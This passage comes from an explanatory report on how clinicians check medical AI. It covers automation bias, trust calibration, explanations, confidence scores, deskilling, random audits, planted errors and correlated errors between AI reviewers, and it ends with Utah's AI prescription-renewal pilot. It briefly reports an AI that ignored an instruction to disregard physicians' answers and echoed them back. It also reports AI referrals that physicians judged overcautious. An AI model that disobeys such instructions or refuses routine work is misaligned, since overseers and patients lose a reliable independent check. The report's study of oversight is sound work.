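An invented example shows why that record would matter. Suppose a woman who lives alone has two falls a year from which she cannot get up, and her daughter visits once a day. Each fall goes unnoticed for an average of 12 hours, which adds up to 24 hours a year. A detector that brings immediate help for 90% of falls reduces the total to 2.4 hours. If the daughter then visits only once a week, the falls the detector misses go unnoticed for an average of three and a half days, and the total rises to 16.8 hours.

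The mother is still better off than she was without the detector, but she has lost two-thirds of its benefit. The daughter might reasonably accept this in return for about 300 fewer visits a year. But if she thinks the detector catches every fall, she will not know that there is a trade-off.

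## Whether trust can be matched to reliability

A daughter who knew that the fall detector missed one fall in ten could weigh that against the trouble of visiting. Researchers have tried to match people's trust to a machine's reliability in this way through training, explanations, confidence scores, and changes to the order of work and to the screen. Some of these methods lead people to accept less wrong advice, but they often change how much right advice people accept too, so a hospital has to consider both effects.

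### What counts as an improvement

Suppose clinicians accept 60% of a system's wrong advice and 90% of its right advice. After a course on the dangers of AI, they accept 40% of the wrong advice and 80% of the right advice. The course seems to have worked, because acceptance of wrong advice fell twice as far. Suppose also that rejecting wrong advice always yields the right answer, and that rejecting right advice always yields a wrong one. If the AI is right in a share r of cases, the course does more good than harm only when

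0.20 × (1 − r) > 0.10 × r

which means that r must be below two thirds. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the course would prevent 20 errors in every 1,000 cases and cause 90 new ones.

If accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice do equal harm, the course is worthwhile only if it reduces acceptance of wrong advice by more than r ÷ (1 − r) times as much as it reduces acceptance of right advice, where r is the share of the AI's advice that is right. That is nine times as much for an AI that is right 90% of the time, and about 32 times for one that is right 97% of the time. If accepting wrong advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the course is worthwhile for an AI that is right less than about 95% of the time.

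The example may overstate the course's benefit, because a clinician who rejects a wrong diagnosis could replace it with another wrong one. Experiments with many planted errors can also overstate the benefit, because anything that makes people more suspicious will tend to raise their accuracy. The same suspicion could lower accuracy in a hospital where the AI is rarely wrong. The two acceptance rates are therefore more informative than overall accuracy, although many experiments don't report them.

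### Training and seeing the AI fail

Twenty hours of training did not stop planted errors from lowering physicians' scores in the Pakistani trial. Practice at catching errors might help more than instruction about them. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice, and pausing whenever the advice conflicts with the patient's condition. It tests neither idea, and no trial seems to have tested such simulations with clinicians.

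The best recent evidence on how people respond to seeing an AI fail comes from a study of laypeople. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, and then discuss five of them with a chatbot for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then measured how often it changed people's minds in the fifth.

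| | Persuaded by a chatbot that had always been right | Persuaded by a chatbot that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People saw the right answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| People did not see the right answers | 38% | 48% |

Without the answers, people could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one, and Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive in that condition. Reliance started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors, which fits the view that people expect machines to be right until they visibly fail. In another of the experiments, people also followed chatbots more often than human advisers (83% against 65%).

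Even when people were shown the correct answers, they learned more about whom to trust than about what to believe. A chatbot with a perfect record could still persuade them of a wrong answer in the last conversation. Overall, chatbots were little more persuasive when they argued for the truth, except with people who were already very confident. Feedback that raises trust in a reliable system may therefore make people more likely to accept its rare errors.

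A chatbot that is always wrong is also much easier to recognize as unreliable than most medical software. If a system errs in 3% of cases, a clinician who learns the correct answer in five cases has only a 14% chance of seeing an error.

In care, feedback may also be much less clear than a right answer on a screen, as it was when Vinas and colleagues gave physicians a worthless AI classification of patients' sensitivity to a drug. Physicians who gave the drug to more of the supposedly low-sensitivity patients thought it worked better for those patients. Because the labels led physicians to treat fewer of these patients, there was less evidence that the labels were wrong. A hospital could avoid this by checking some cases regardless of the AI's output, but a missed cancer may not be discovered for years.

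Simulations would give clinicians immediate feedback, but if half of the practice cases contain errors, clinicians may conclude that errors are common and reject a lot of correct advice on the ward. Practice would be more useful if it taught them which kinds of case the system gets wrong.

### Explanations

An explanation can make a check more worthwhile by making it quicker or by making an error easier to find. Both require the clinician to compare the explanation with something else, such as the scan or the patient. If the clinician can't do that, the explanation may only make the system seem more reliable.

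A convincing explanation is often poor evidence that an answer is right. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and can give a convincing explanation for 90% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. Of the answers with convincing explanations, 81% will be right, so a clinician should trust them only slightly more than the AI's answers overall. A clinician who is much more reassured by the explanations will accept more right answers, but also more wrong ones.

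Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, showed ten Italian clinicians predictions of whether patients with COVID-19 needed to be in hospital. Each clinician reviewed ten cases, and each prediction came with three kinds of explanation. One kind listed how far each finding, such as age or a blood result, had pushed the prediction towards hospital or home. Half of the predictions were wrong. The clinicians knew that some were, but on average they agreed with 86% of all the predictions. Even if they agreed with every right prediction, they must have agreed with at least 72% of the wrong ones.

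Every group in the experiment saw explanations, so the clinicians might have agreed just as often if they had seen only the predictions. The right predictions also came first, which may have built trust. And a prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, which may not always have been best for the patient.

Explanations can fail because they are inaccurate. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, point out that many explanations come from a second, simpler model that only approximates the model being explained. If the two matched completely, nobody would need the second, because the first would already be understandable. But even an explanation that matches the model doesn't protect anyone from a wrong prediction. In Bergomi and colleagues' study, the clinicians' preferred explanation method agreed with the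 underlying model in all 50 cases, including those the model got wrong.

More interactive explanations have not clearly solved the problem. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested a system that charts a patient's risk over time and lets clinicians look up the results behind each prediction. The 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians who used it felt more confident and found the work less demanding, but were no more accurate. Senior clinicians used the system to challenge the AI's reasoning and took slightly longer, while junior ones explored the data less. More confidence without more accuracy is worrying because it could discourage people from seeking a second opinion.

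Clinicians don't always follow an explanation they like. In the agentic AI study by Yan and colleagues, physicians preferred the agentic model's reasoning in 265 cases but ranked its answer first in only 153 of them. Ratings of explanations are therefore a poor substitute for measuring what people do.

Reviews have found that explanations have mixed effects on trust as well as accuracy. According to *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, explanations raise clinicians' trust when they are clear, short and clinically relevant, and may lower it when they are confusing. An explanation can have all three of those qualities even when the advice is wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes a more encouraging experiment in which clinicians given explanations were better overall at accepting right recommendations and rejecting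 wrong ones. It also found that over-reliance was a particular problem when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

Explanations seem to help most when they show where the AI may have gone wrong. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which such explanations improved people's decisions more than a general account of the AI's reasoning. For instance, a sepsis program could show that its risk score depends on a blood result from 14 hours ago. A nurse could then check for a newer result, which is much easier than judging a paragraph about why the patient is probably stable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check.

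### Confidence scores and silence

Confidence scores could help people decide which answers to check. They work only if they are calibrated, so that the AI is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* notes that modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated, but it also cites research in which confidence scores improved medical diagnosis.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested three ways of showing a language model's uncertainty. They asked 192 people who did not work in medicine eight hard medical questions, and gave them AI answers that were wrong half the time. People saw no uncertainty, one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words. They could also follow links or search the web.

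| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with wrong answers | Agreed with right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.7% | 82.7% |
| The whole answer | 55.1% | 76.6% |
| Each reasoning step | 51.9% | 82.0% |
| Individual words | 57.3% | 88.6% |

Shading the words made people agree with the AI about six percentage points more often, whether it was right or wrong. The single score seems to have done worse in both cases, though the difference could be due to chance. None of the displays made people significantly more accurate or changed how long they took.

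Showing people scores for the reasoning steps made them check less. They clicked on a link for 32% of questions, down from 56% without scores, and searched the web for 25%, down from 34%. They may have treated the scores as a check already done, much as the nurse at UCSF thought the barcode scan had confirmed the order. But the same model produced both the scores and the answers, and Villavicencio and colleagues note that such models often remain overconfident when they are wrong.

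Explaining the AI's uncertainty may not add much either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were slightly less confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was low. But their confidence was almost the same whether they saw an explanation of the uncertainty (5.78 out of 7), an explanation of the AI's verdict (5.70) or no explanation (5.78). Their self-reported reliance on the AI did not differ significantly either.

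An AI could instead withhold answers when its confidence is low. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a paper on AI that answers questions about medical images, suggests showing clinicians a recommendation only when the AI's confidence exceeds a threshold, so that they verify fewer, more reliable suggestions. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10 of 100 cases and withholds its 20 least confident answers, six of which are wrong. Four of the remaining 80 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 10% to 5%. If its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the 20 withheld answers will include only about two errors, and the rate will stay at about 10%.

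The clinician has to handle the 20 withheld cases without the AI, so it saves no time on the hardest patients. The remaining errors are also in answers the AI gave with high confidence, and a clinician who knows about the threshold has less reason to look for them.

An AI that sometimes abstains from giving advice may affect experts and non-experts differently. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports that experts who received advice on every question gradually took less notice of it, and that this happened less when the AI sometimes abstained. When the experts' first answer was wrong, their odds of accepting the advice were about 2.6 times as high with an AI that sometimes abstained, though this result fell just short of statistical significance. Non-experts seemed to accept advice less often when the AI sometimes abstained, but this may be due to chance.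 The comparison covers only advice that would have helped or made no difference, so it does not show whether abstention protects anyone from wrong advice.

### Who answers first

Clinicians who record their own judgement before seeing the AI's can compare the two, and are less likely to start from the AI's answer and look only for reasons to agree. They also have to work through the whole case themselves.

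Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders with 70 US physicians, almost all in internal medicine, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. Of these, 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary reference material, and then gave the case and their answers to the AI. The system could produce a table showing where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis.

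| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physicians answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Physicians saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups did better than physicians without AI, but the overall difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts that would matter most to a patient. They also seemed to be quicker, averaging 631 seconds per case, compared with 688 for the other group, or 723 once the researchers excluded six people who had not followed the instructions. The larger gap, 92 seconds per case, adds up to about half an hour over 20 patients.

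This does not show that the AI should always go first. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI scored higher than the physicians did alone. Anything that led physicians to rely more on the AI would tend to raise their scores, even if they became no better at judging its advice. If the AI were worse than the physicians, the same order could lower their scores.

The trial also revealed a problem with asking the AI for a second opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had answered first, but in only 3% when the AI had answered first. Everett and colleagues think the AI anchored on the physician's answers, although they had instructed it to disregard them. A physician who takes such agreement as confirmation is partly relying on a repetition of their own answer. A hospital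 could avoid this by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the physician's answer, and hiding the result until the physician has finished.

Second opinions raised the physicians' scores for the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12. But people can hold on to a first answer too firmly, as the dermatologists in the skin lesion experiment seemed to do.

Recording a first judgement also lets a hospital ask why someone changed it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes trainee radiologists who reassessed mammograms with AI. When they changed a rating, they said about equally often that the AI had pointed out something they had missed and that they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. A hospital that recorded these reasons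 could see whether its staff were looking at the image again or just accepting the result.

### Making people compare

Some systems are designed to make people think, either by giving them less direct advice or by requiring them to do something before they can accept it. AI, Take the Wheel cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such requirements reduced over-reliance. They may not do so in every setting.

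Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six difficult sepsis cases. The physicians had to choose a combination of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible choice in advance. Some physicians saw one recommended treatment, some saw two or three options to consider, and some saw one to three options to avoid. The researchers expected the less direct formats to make physicians reason for themselves and rely less on bad advice.

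| | Best treatment chosen | Best treatment if physicians had always followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. No format was clearly better or worse than having no AI, although the single recommendation came close to a clear improvement.

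The physicians managed this by adapting the AI's advice, which was usually not the best. When a recommendation was poor, they tended to choose a treatment one step away from it, such as a little more fluid, and these treatments were often good. They moved away less when the recommendation was good. They still accepted some poor recommendations unchanged. Warnings about treatments to avoid sometimes led physicians away from good ones. They chose the treatments the AI had wrongly warned against only 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without AI.

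Several physicians who saw conflicting options found them confusing or frustrating. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that the options distracted physicians from the patient, while a single recommendation was simple enough to leave them time to think. The median decision took 106 seconds, so physicians had little attention to spare. One physician wrote that the AI made them think more because it felt like being watched.

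In the break-even example, people can only accept or reject advice, not adapt it. Adapting advice is possible when treatments vary by degree, as with doses and fluids, but less so when a radiologist must decide whether to call a patient back.

The study also shows why telling clinicians an AI's average accuracy may not be enough. In the records of 6,928 patients, the AI's choices looked better overall than the original clinicians' choices, but for patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, the advantage disappeared and may have reversed. A physician who had heard only the overall result would have trusted the AI too much with the patients hardest to treat.

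### What the screen shows and the record keeps

Before the experiment with mock jurors, Bernstein's group studied radiologists directly. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. They had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they saw results that the researchers had made up and attributed to different AI programs. The results were wrong for 12 patients.

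The results were identical in all three sessions. The researchers changed only whether they told the radiologists that the AI's result would be saved, and whether a box marked the suspicious area on X-rays the AI had called abnormal. They left out one radiologist who had suspected the purpose of the study. For the 12 patients with wrong results, the other five made these errors:

| | Missed cancers when the AI said "normal" | Unneeded scans when the AI said "abnormal" |
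|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result saved, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result not saved, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result saved, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong AI results did a great deal of harm in every format, but the box reduced it. With the box, radiologists missed fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed and correctly followed up more of the cancers that it had found. The box helps however accurate the AI is, because it lowers acceptance of wrong advice and also raises acceptance of right advice, which is hard to do together with most interventions.

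The boxes on X-rays the AI had flagged as abnormal also helped radiologists with those it had called normal, which had no box, though the reason is less obvious. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved radiologists effort on the flagged images and left them more attention for the rest. If so, the improvement had little to do with what the radiologists believed about the AI, which supports the workload view.

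Radiologists ordered fewer unneeded scans when they thought that the AI's result would not be saved. This is consistent with a fear of disagreeing with a machine on the record, even though nobody in the experiment could be sued. But deleting results would make it harder for patients and investigators to find out what went wrong. A hospital could instead keep both the AI's result and the radiologist's reasons for rejecting it, though writing down the reasons would take time.

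These differences come from very few decisions. Only four patients had cancers that the AI missed, which gives 20 readings per session, and the box prevented two or three misses among them. The session with the box also always came last, after the radiologists had seen the same X-rays three times. The harm from wrong AI results is much clearer than the benefit of any one format.

### Evidence from clinicians and laypeople

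Practising clinicians took part in the experiments on the order of answers, the format of sepsis advice and the box on X-rays. They worked on written cases or stored images, so none of these effects has been shown on a ward. The benefit of seeing right answers and the effects of different uncertainty displays were found in people without clinical training. Clinicians might make better use of a confidence score because they can compare it with their own findings, or they might ignore it because they are busier.

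Even studies of clinicians often leave the reason for an effect unclear. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found only five studies that measured clinicians' performance, decisions and attitudes to AI together. Without all three measures, an intervention that improves trust can look the same as one that makes checking easier.

### How much perfect calibration could gain

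Matching trust perfectly to reliability might not help much, because even someone who relies on an AI to the right degree can't correct an error that neither of them can detect. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analyses this limit with a mathematical model and data from an earlier experiment.

In their model, a person and an AI have partly overlapping evidence about a yes-or-no question. The model measures the strength of evidence in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of "yes" to the chance of "no". Log-odds from independent sources can be added, but adding them when the evidence overlaps counts the shared part twice, a mistake called correlation neglect. The radiologists who treated the AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own seem to have made this mistake.

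Let λ be the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If the person and the AI are equally good, the log-odds of each should get a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + λ). Suppose a doctor and an AI are each 88% sure of a diagnosis, which is a log-odds of 2, and half of the AI's evidence overlaps with the doctor's. If the doctor simply adds the two log-odds, the total is 4, or 98% certainty. With the correct weight of two thirds, the total is 2.67, or about 94%. The chance of being wrong is then more than three times what the doctor thinks, which could matter in deciding whether to order another test.

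When a weaker AI mostly repeats what a person already knows, counting the shared evidence twice can make the person less accurate than they would be alone. Suppose the person is right 76.0% of the time alone, the AI is right 69.1% of the time, and 90% of the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's. By the model's formulas, a person who gives the AI's evidence full weight will be right 75.3% of the time. Giving it half weight raises this to 75.9%, so trusting the AI less partly makes up for ignoring the overlap. Even ideal weights give only 76.1%, because the AI adds so little new evidence.

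Kong and colleagues then applied the model to ChatBench, an experiment in which crowd workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two AI models. AI raised their average accuracy from 61% to 82%, although they gave its evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. To estimate the gain from better calibration, the researchers took the cases where a worker and the AI disagreed and replaced the worker's final choice with that of a simulated rule. The rule chose the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and how often the AI got that question right.

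| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Workers with AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| Workers with AI, simulated calibration | 87.7% | 78.1% |

With GPT-4o, the stronger model, calibration added 2.6 percentage points and removed about a sixth of the remaining errors. The AI was right in most disagreements, so the rule followed it 92% of the time, compared with 70% for the workers. Most of the gain therefore came from deferring more often, as supporters of the third view would recommend.

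With Llama, calibration lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The weaker model was wrong more often, so telling its good answers from its bad ones mattered more. The workers could read each answer and judge its reasoning, whereas the rule used only two numbers. Kong and colleagues conclude that this judgement helped more than better-calibrated trust. A hospital with a weak AI might therefore gain more by making the AI's output easier to check than by adjusting how much staff trust it in general.

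Someone who was well calibrated and also judged the reasoning well could gain more than the rule's 2.6 points. But the rule was based on how often each AI got the same question right when the researchers ran it up to 50 times. A clinician can't know that for a new patient whose diagnosis is still uncertain, so the gain in a clinic could well be smaller.

Both models are now old, and the workers were not clinicians. The overlap was also small, about 7% of the evidence for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks where double counting is a serious problem. Overlap may be much higher in radiology, where the doctor and the AI examine the same image.

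Kong and colleagues suggest training AI to be good at what people do badly, which could make people and AI more accurate together even if the AI became no more accurate on its own. In breast screening, developers could concentrate on the cancers that radiologists tend to miss, and accept a few more AI errors on those that radiologists would find anyway. Radiologists would then have to know which cancers the AI was good at finding, or they might rely on it for the wrong ones.

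## Whether human checking can keep up as AI improves and spreads

When an AI becomes more accurate, the people supervising it see fewer errors and may look less carefully for those that remain. Patients can still end up safer, depending on how far the checking deteriorates. These invented figures for 10,000 cases show both outcomes:

| AI's error rate | Errors made | Share people catch | Errors that get through |
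|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 80% | 200 |
| 5% | 500 | 40% | 300 |
| 1% | 100 | 30% | 70 |

People catch a smaller share of errors each time the AI improves. When the error rate halves from 10% to 5%, the share of errors that people miss triples from 20% to 60%, so more errors get through. At a 1% error rate, people miss 70% of errors, but the AI makes so few that patients are safer than with the original AI. Fewer errors get through only if the error rate falls by a larger factor than the share missed rises.

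There is a limit to the damage poor checking can do, because at worst people miss every error the AI makes. Attentive supervisors of the original AI missed 200 errors in 10,000 cases, or 2%. An AI that errs in fewer than 2% of cases will therefore do better than that AI did with supervision, even if nobody checks it, provided its errors are no more harmful than the ones those supervisors missed.

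Hospitals will probably also use a more accurate AI more often. If the system with a 1% error rate handles 100,000 cases instead of 10,000, human checkers will miss 700 errors. Whether that is worse than the original 200 depends on what would have happened to the other 90,000 patients without the AI. Some might have waited months for a doctor or never seen one.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

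Experiments on visual search suggest that rarity alone makes people miss more of what they are checking for. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

People missed a larger share of the tools when tools were rare, but they missed fewer in total. At the same miss rates, people checking 10,000 images would miss 350 tools at the highest tool frequency, 160 at the middle one and 30 at the lowest. If people missed AI errors in the same way, a better AI would still make care safer. But the participants had to search every image themselves, whereas someone checking an AI can accept its answer without searching.

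The effect also appears among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Half of them showed cancer, but they arrived slowly enough that cancer remained rare in the radiologists' daily work. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. Other differences between a busy clinic and a special session may explain some of that gap.

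An earlier laboratory study, *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* (Gur, Rockette and colleagues, 2003), varied the frequency of abnormalities on chest images from 2% to 28% and found no significant effect on how well readers could tell normal images from abnormal ones. This may be compatible with the later findings, because rarity can make people less willing to call something abnormal without making them worse at seeing it. If so, people who check AI may regain their vigilance fairly quickly when errors become more common.

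### Approving AI drafts

Some clinicians now check AI-drafted replies to patients' messages before sending them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of the ones they used. Time savings were inconsistent. Clinicians who have to rewrite most drafts will at least read them, but they could stop doing so as the drafts improve.

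Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) tested whether primary care physicians notice mistakes in AI-drafted messages to patients (*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*). They gave 20 physicians a simulated inbox in which four AI drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed about two thirds of the errors, and only one dealt with all four. Each faulty draft was sent unedited by between 35% and 45% of the physicians.

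A physician who sends a faulty draft unedited may have skimmed it, or may have read it closely without recognising the problem. Slowing down would help only a physician who skimmed. The study was also small, and nobody's health depended on the replies.

Some errors are so rare that a clinician has little practice at catching them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a study that used messages from patients aged 12 to 17 and from adults writing on their behalf. In fewer than 1% of cases, the AI disclosed confidential information that nobody had asked for. Even at 1%, a doctor who approves 20 drafts a day would see such a disclosure only about once a week.

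Checking gets harder as the number of drafts grows. If a doctor has 50 drafts to approve and takes two minutes to compare each one with the patient's record, the checking takes an hour and 40 minutes. Just reading the drafts might take 25 minutes. A doctor with half an hour free will have to skip most of the comparisons, whatever they think of the AI.

### Losing the skill to check

Bainbridge warned in 1983 that operators lose skills they no longer practise. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to detect growths during colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

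Before the doctors began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they began using it, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it, a drop of 6 percentage points.

Critics doubted that lost skill was the whole explanation. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the doctors also became busier. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so tiredness or haste could have lowered detection. The patients may have differed too. Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. If the AI helped at all, something other than lost skill was probably lowering detection.

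In an October 2026 review, Sánchez treats the finding as a signal for further research because it comes from a single before-and-after study. That study doesn't show how large the loss is or how long it lasts. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then test both groups without it.

Doctors can lose skill while their patients benefit, as long as the AI stays on. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. But doctors need to be able to work without the system when it is unavailable, and to spot growths it misses. A hospital could have doctors do some colonoscopies without AI to maintain and measure that skill, though those patients would not get the AI's help.

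### Alternatives to checking every case

If people can't check every case well, a hospital can use their time in other ways:

| Method | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits | Fairly common errors, including kinds nobody suspected | Very rare errors and those the auditor can't recognise |
| Planted test errors | Staff who are too busy, inattentive or unskilled to catch errors | AI errors unlike the planted ones |
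| Referral of uncertain cases | Errors in answers the AI gives with low confidence | Errors in answers the AI gives with high confidence |
| Outcome monitoring | Harm that nobody recognised as an AI error | Harm that is small, slow or hard to trace to the AI |
| A second AI as reviewer | Errors in any case, at little cost | Errors that both systems make |

In a random audit, an expert works through a sample of cases chosen by chance. If the AI errs at a rate p, the chance of finding no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit on the error rate after a clean audit, with 95% confidence:

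p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 audited cases with no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, or 1,000 errors in a million cases.

The upper limit on the error rate is higher if the auditors overlook errors. If they recognise only half, a clean audit of 3,000 cases puts the limit at about 0.2%. The limit is also much higher for small groups of patients. If 2% of patients have a rare condition, only about 60 of the 3,000 cases will be theirs, and the limit for them will be nearly 5% even if the auditors catch every error.

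Hospitals can test the people who check AI drafts by planting errors in the drafts. Airports similarly add images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real luggage. Suppose a hospital plants 100 errors and doctors catch 60. If the doctors also catch 30 real errors in the same period, the AI probably made about 50, of which 20 got through. This estimate assumes that planted errors are as easy to catch as real ones, but the people who write them may make them too obvious. The hospital also has to stop any planted error from reaching a patient.

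Planted errors may improve checking as well as measure it. Wolfe's group later found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again. But clinicians who often see planted errors may become too suspicious of good advice.

Referral concentrates people's time on cases the AI flags as difficult or risky. The best evidence for it comes from the Swedish MASAI trial. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there, but in the AI group only the cases the AI scored as highest risk had two readers, and the rest had one. Sánchez reports that this reduced the reading workload by 44% and that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading.

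Radiologists might also have missed more cancers in the cases that only one of them read. To check, the researchers counted cancers found between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, so the reduced checking did not seem to cause more missed cancers. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show that a hospital could leave the low-risk ones unread.

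Counting those later cancers is an example of outcome monitoring. It can reveal errors that both the AI and the radiologist missed, but the results take years. Small effects are also hard to detect this way. Suppose 1% of patients would normally need hospital care within a month, and an AI's bad advice raises this to 1.1%. Researchers would need to compare about 160,000 patients treated with the AI and as many treated without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

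### When two AI systems agree

A second AI can review every case cheaply and does not get tired. Its value depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two systems each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly in 1% of cases:

| | Errors are independent | Half of each system's errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| The systems agree | 98.0% of cases | 99.0% of cases |
| Both are wrong | 0.01% of cases | 0.5% of cases |
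| Chance of error when they agree | About 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 200 |

When an AI reviewer shares the first system's errors, the two agree more often, but their agreement is about 50 times less trustworthy. A hospital that judged reviewers by how often they agreed with the first system would prefer the one that gave less protection.

Language models share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Buying a second AI system from another company to check the first may therefore help less than a hospital expects. Before relying on the second system, the hospital could test it on cases the first is known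 to have got wrong.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing a plan to phase out physicians' review of individual AI decisions. In January 2026 it allowed a company called Doctronic to use AI to renew prescriptions. Patients verify their identity and photograph the label on their medicine. The AI then asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in their health, and either approves the renewal or refers the patient to a physician. It can't start new treatments, change existing ones or renew controlled drugs.

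Physician review is due to decrease in three phases, set out in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026):

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

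Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can refer a renewal back to one. A second Doctronic AI reviews every interaction. If it makes the same errors as the AI that approves renewals, it may miss the most important mistakes.

By the audit formula, the serious error rate could still be as high as 1.2% if physicians found no serious errors among the first 250 patients, and about 0.24% if they found none among the first 1,250. If the system then handled 10,000 renewals a month and made a serious error in one of every 1,000, a 5% sample would have only a 40% chance of including any of that month's ten errors.

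TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months. Physicians agreed with 91% of these recommendations and wanted more information about the rest. The AI referred the other cases to physicians, who considered 31% of those referrals overcautious.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that a second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had not approved, and that at least one of the two agreed with the AI in 97% of cases. In the other 3%, both physicians independently wanted to know more before renewing. The physicians relied on information the AI had gathered, so the 97% figure would not reveal a symptom that the AI had failed to ask about.

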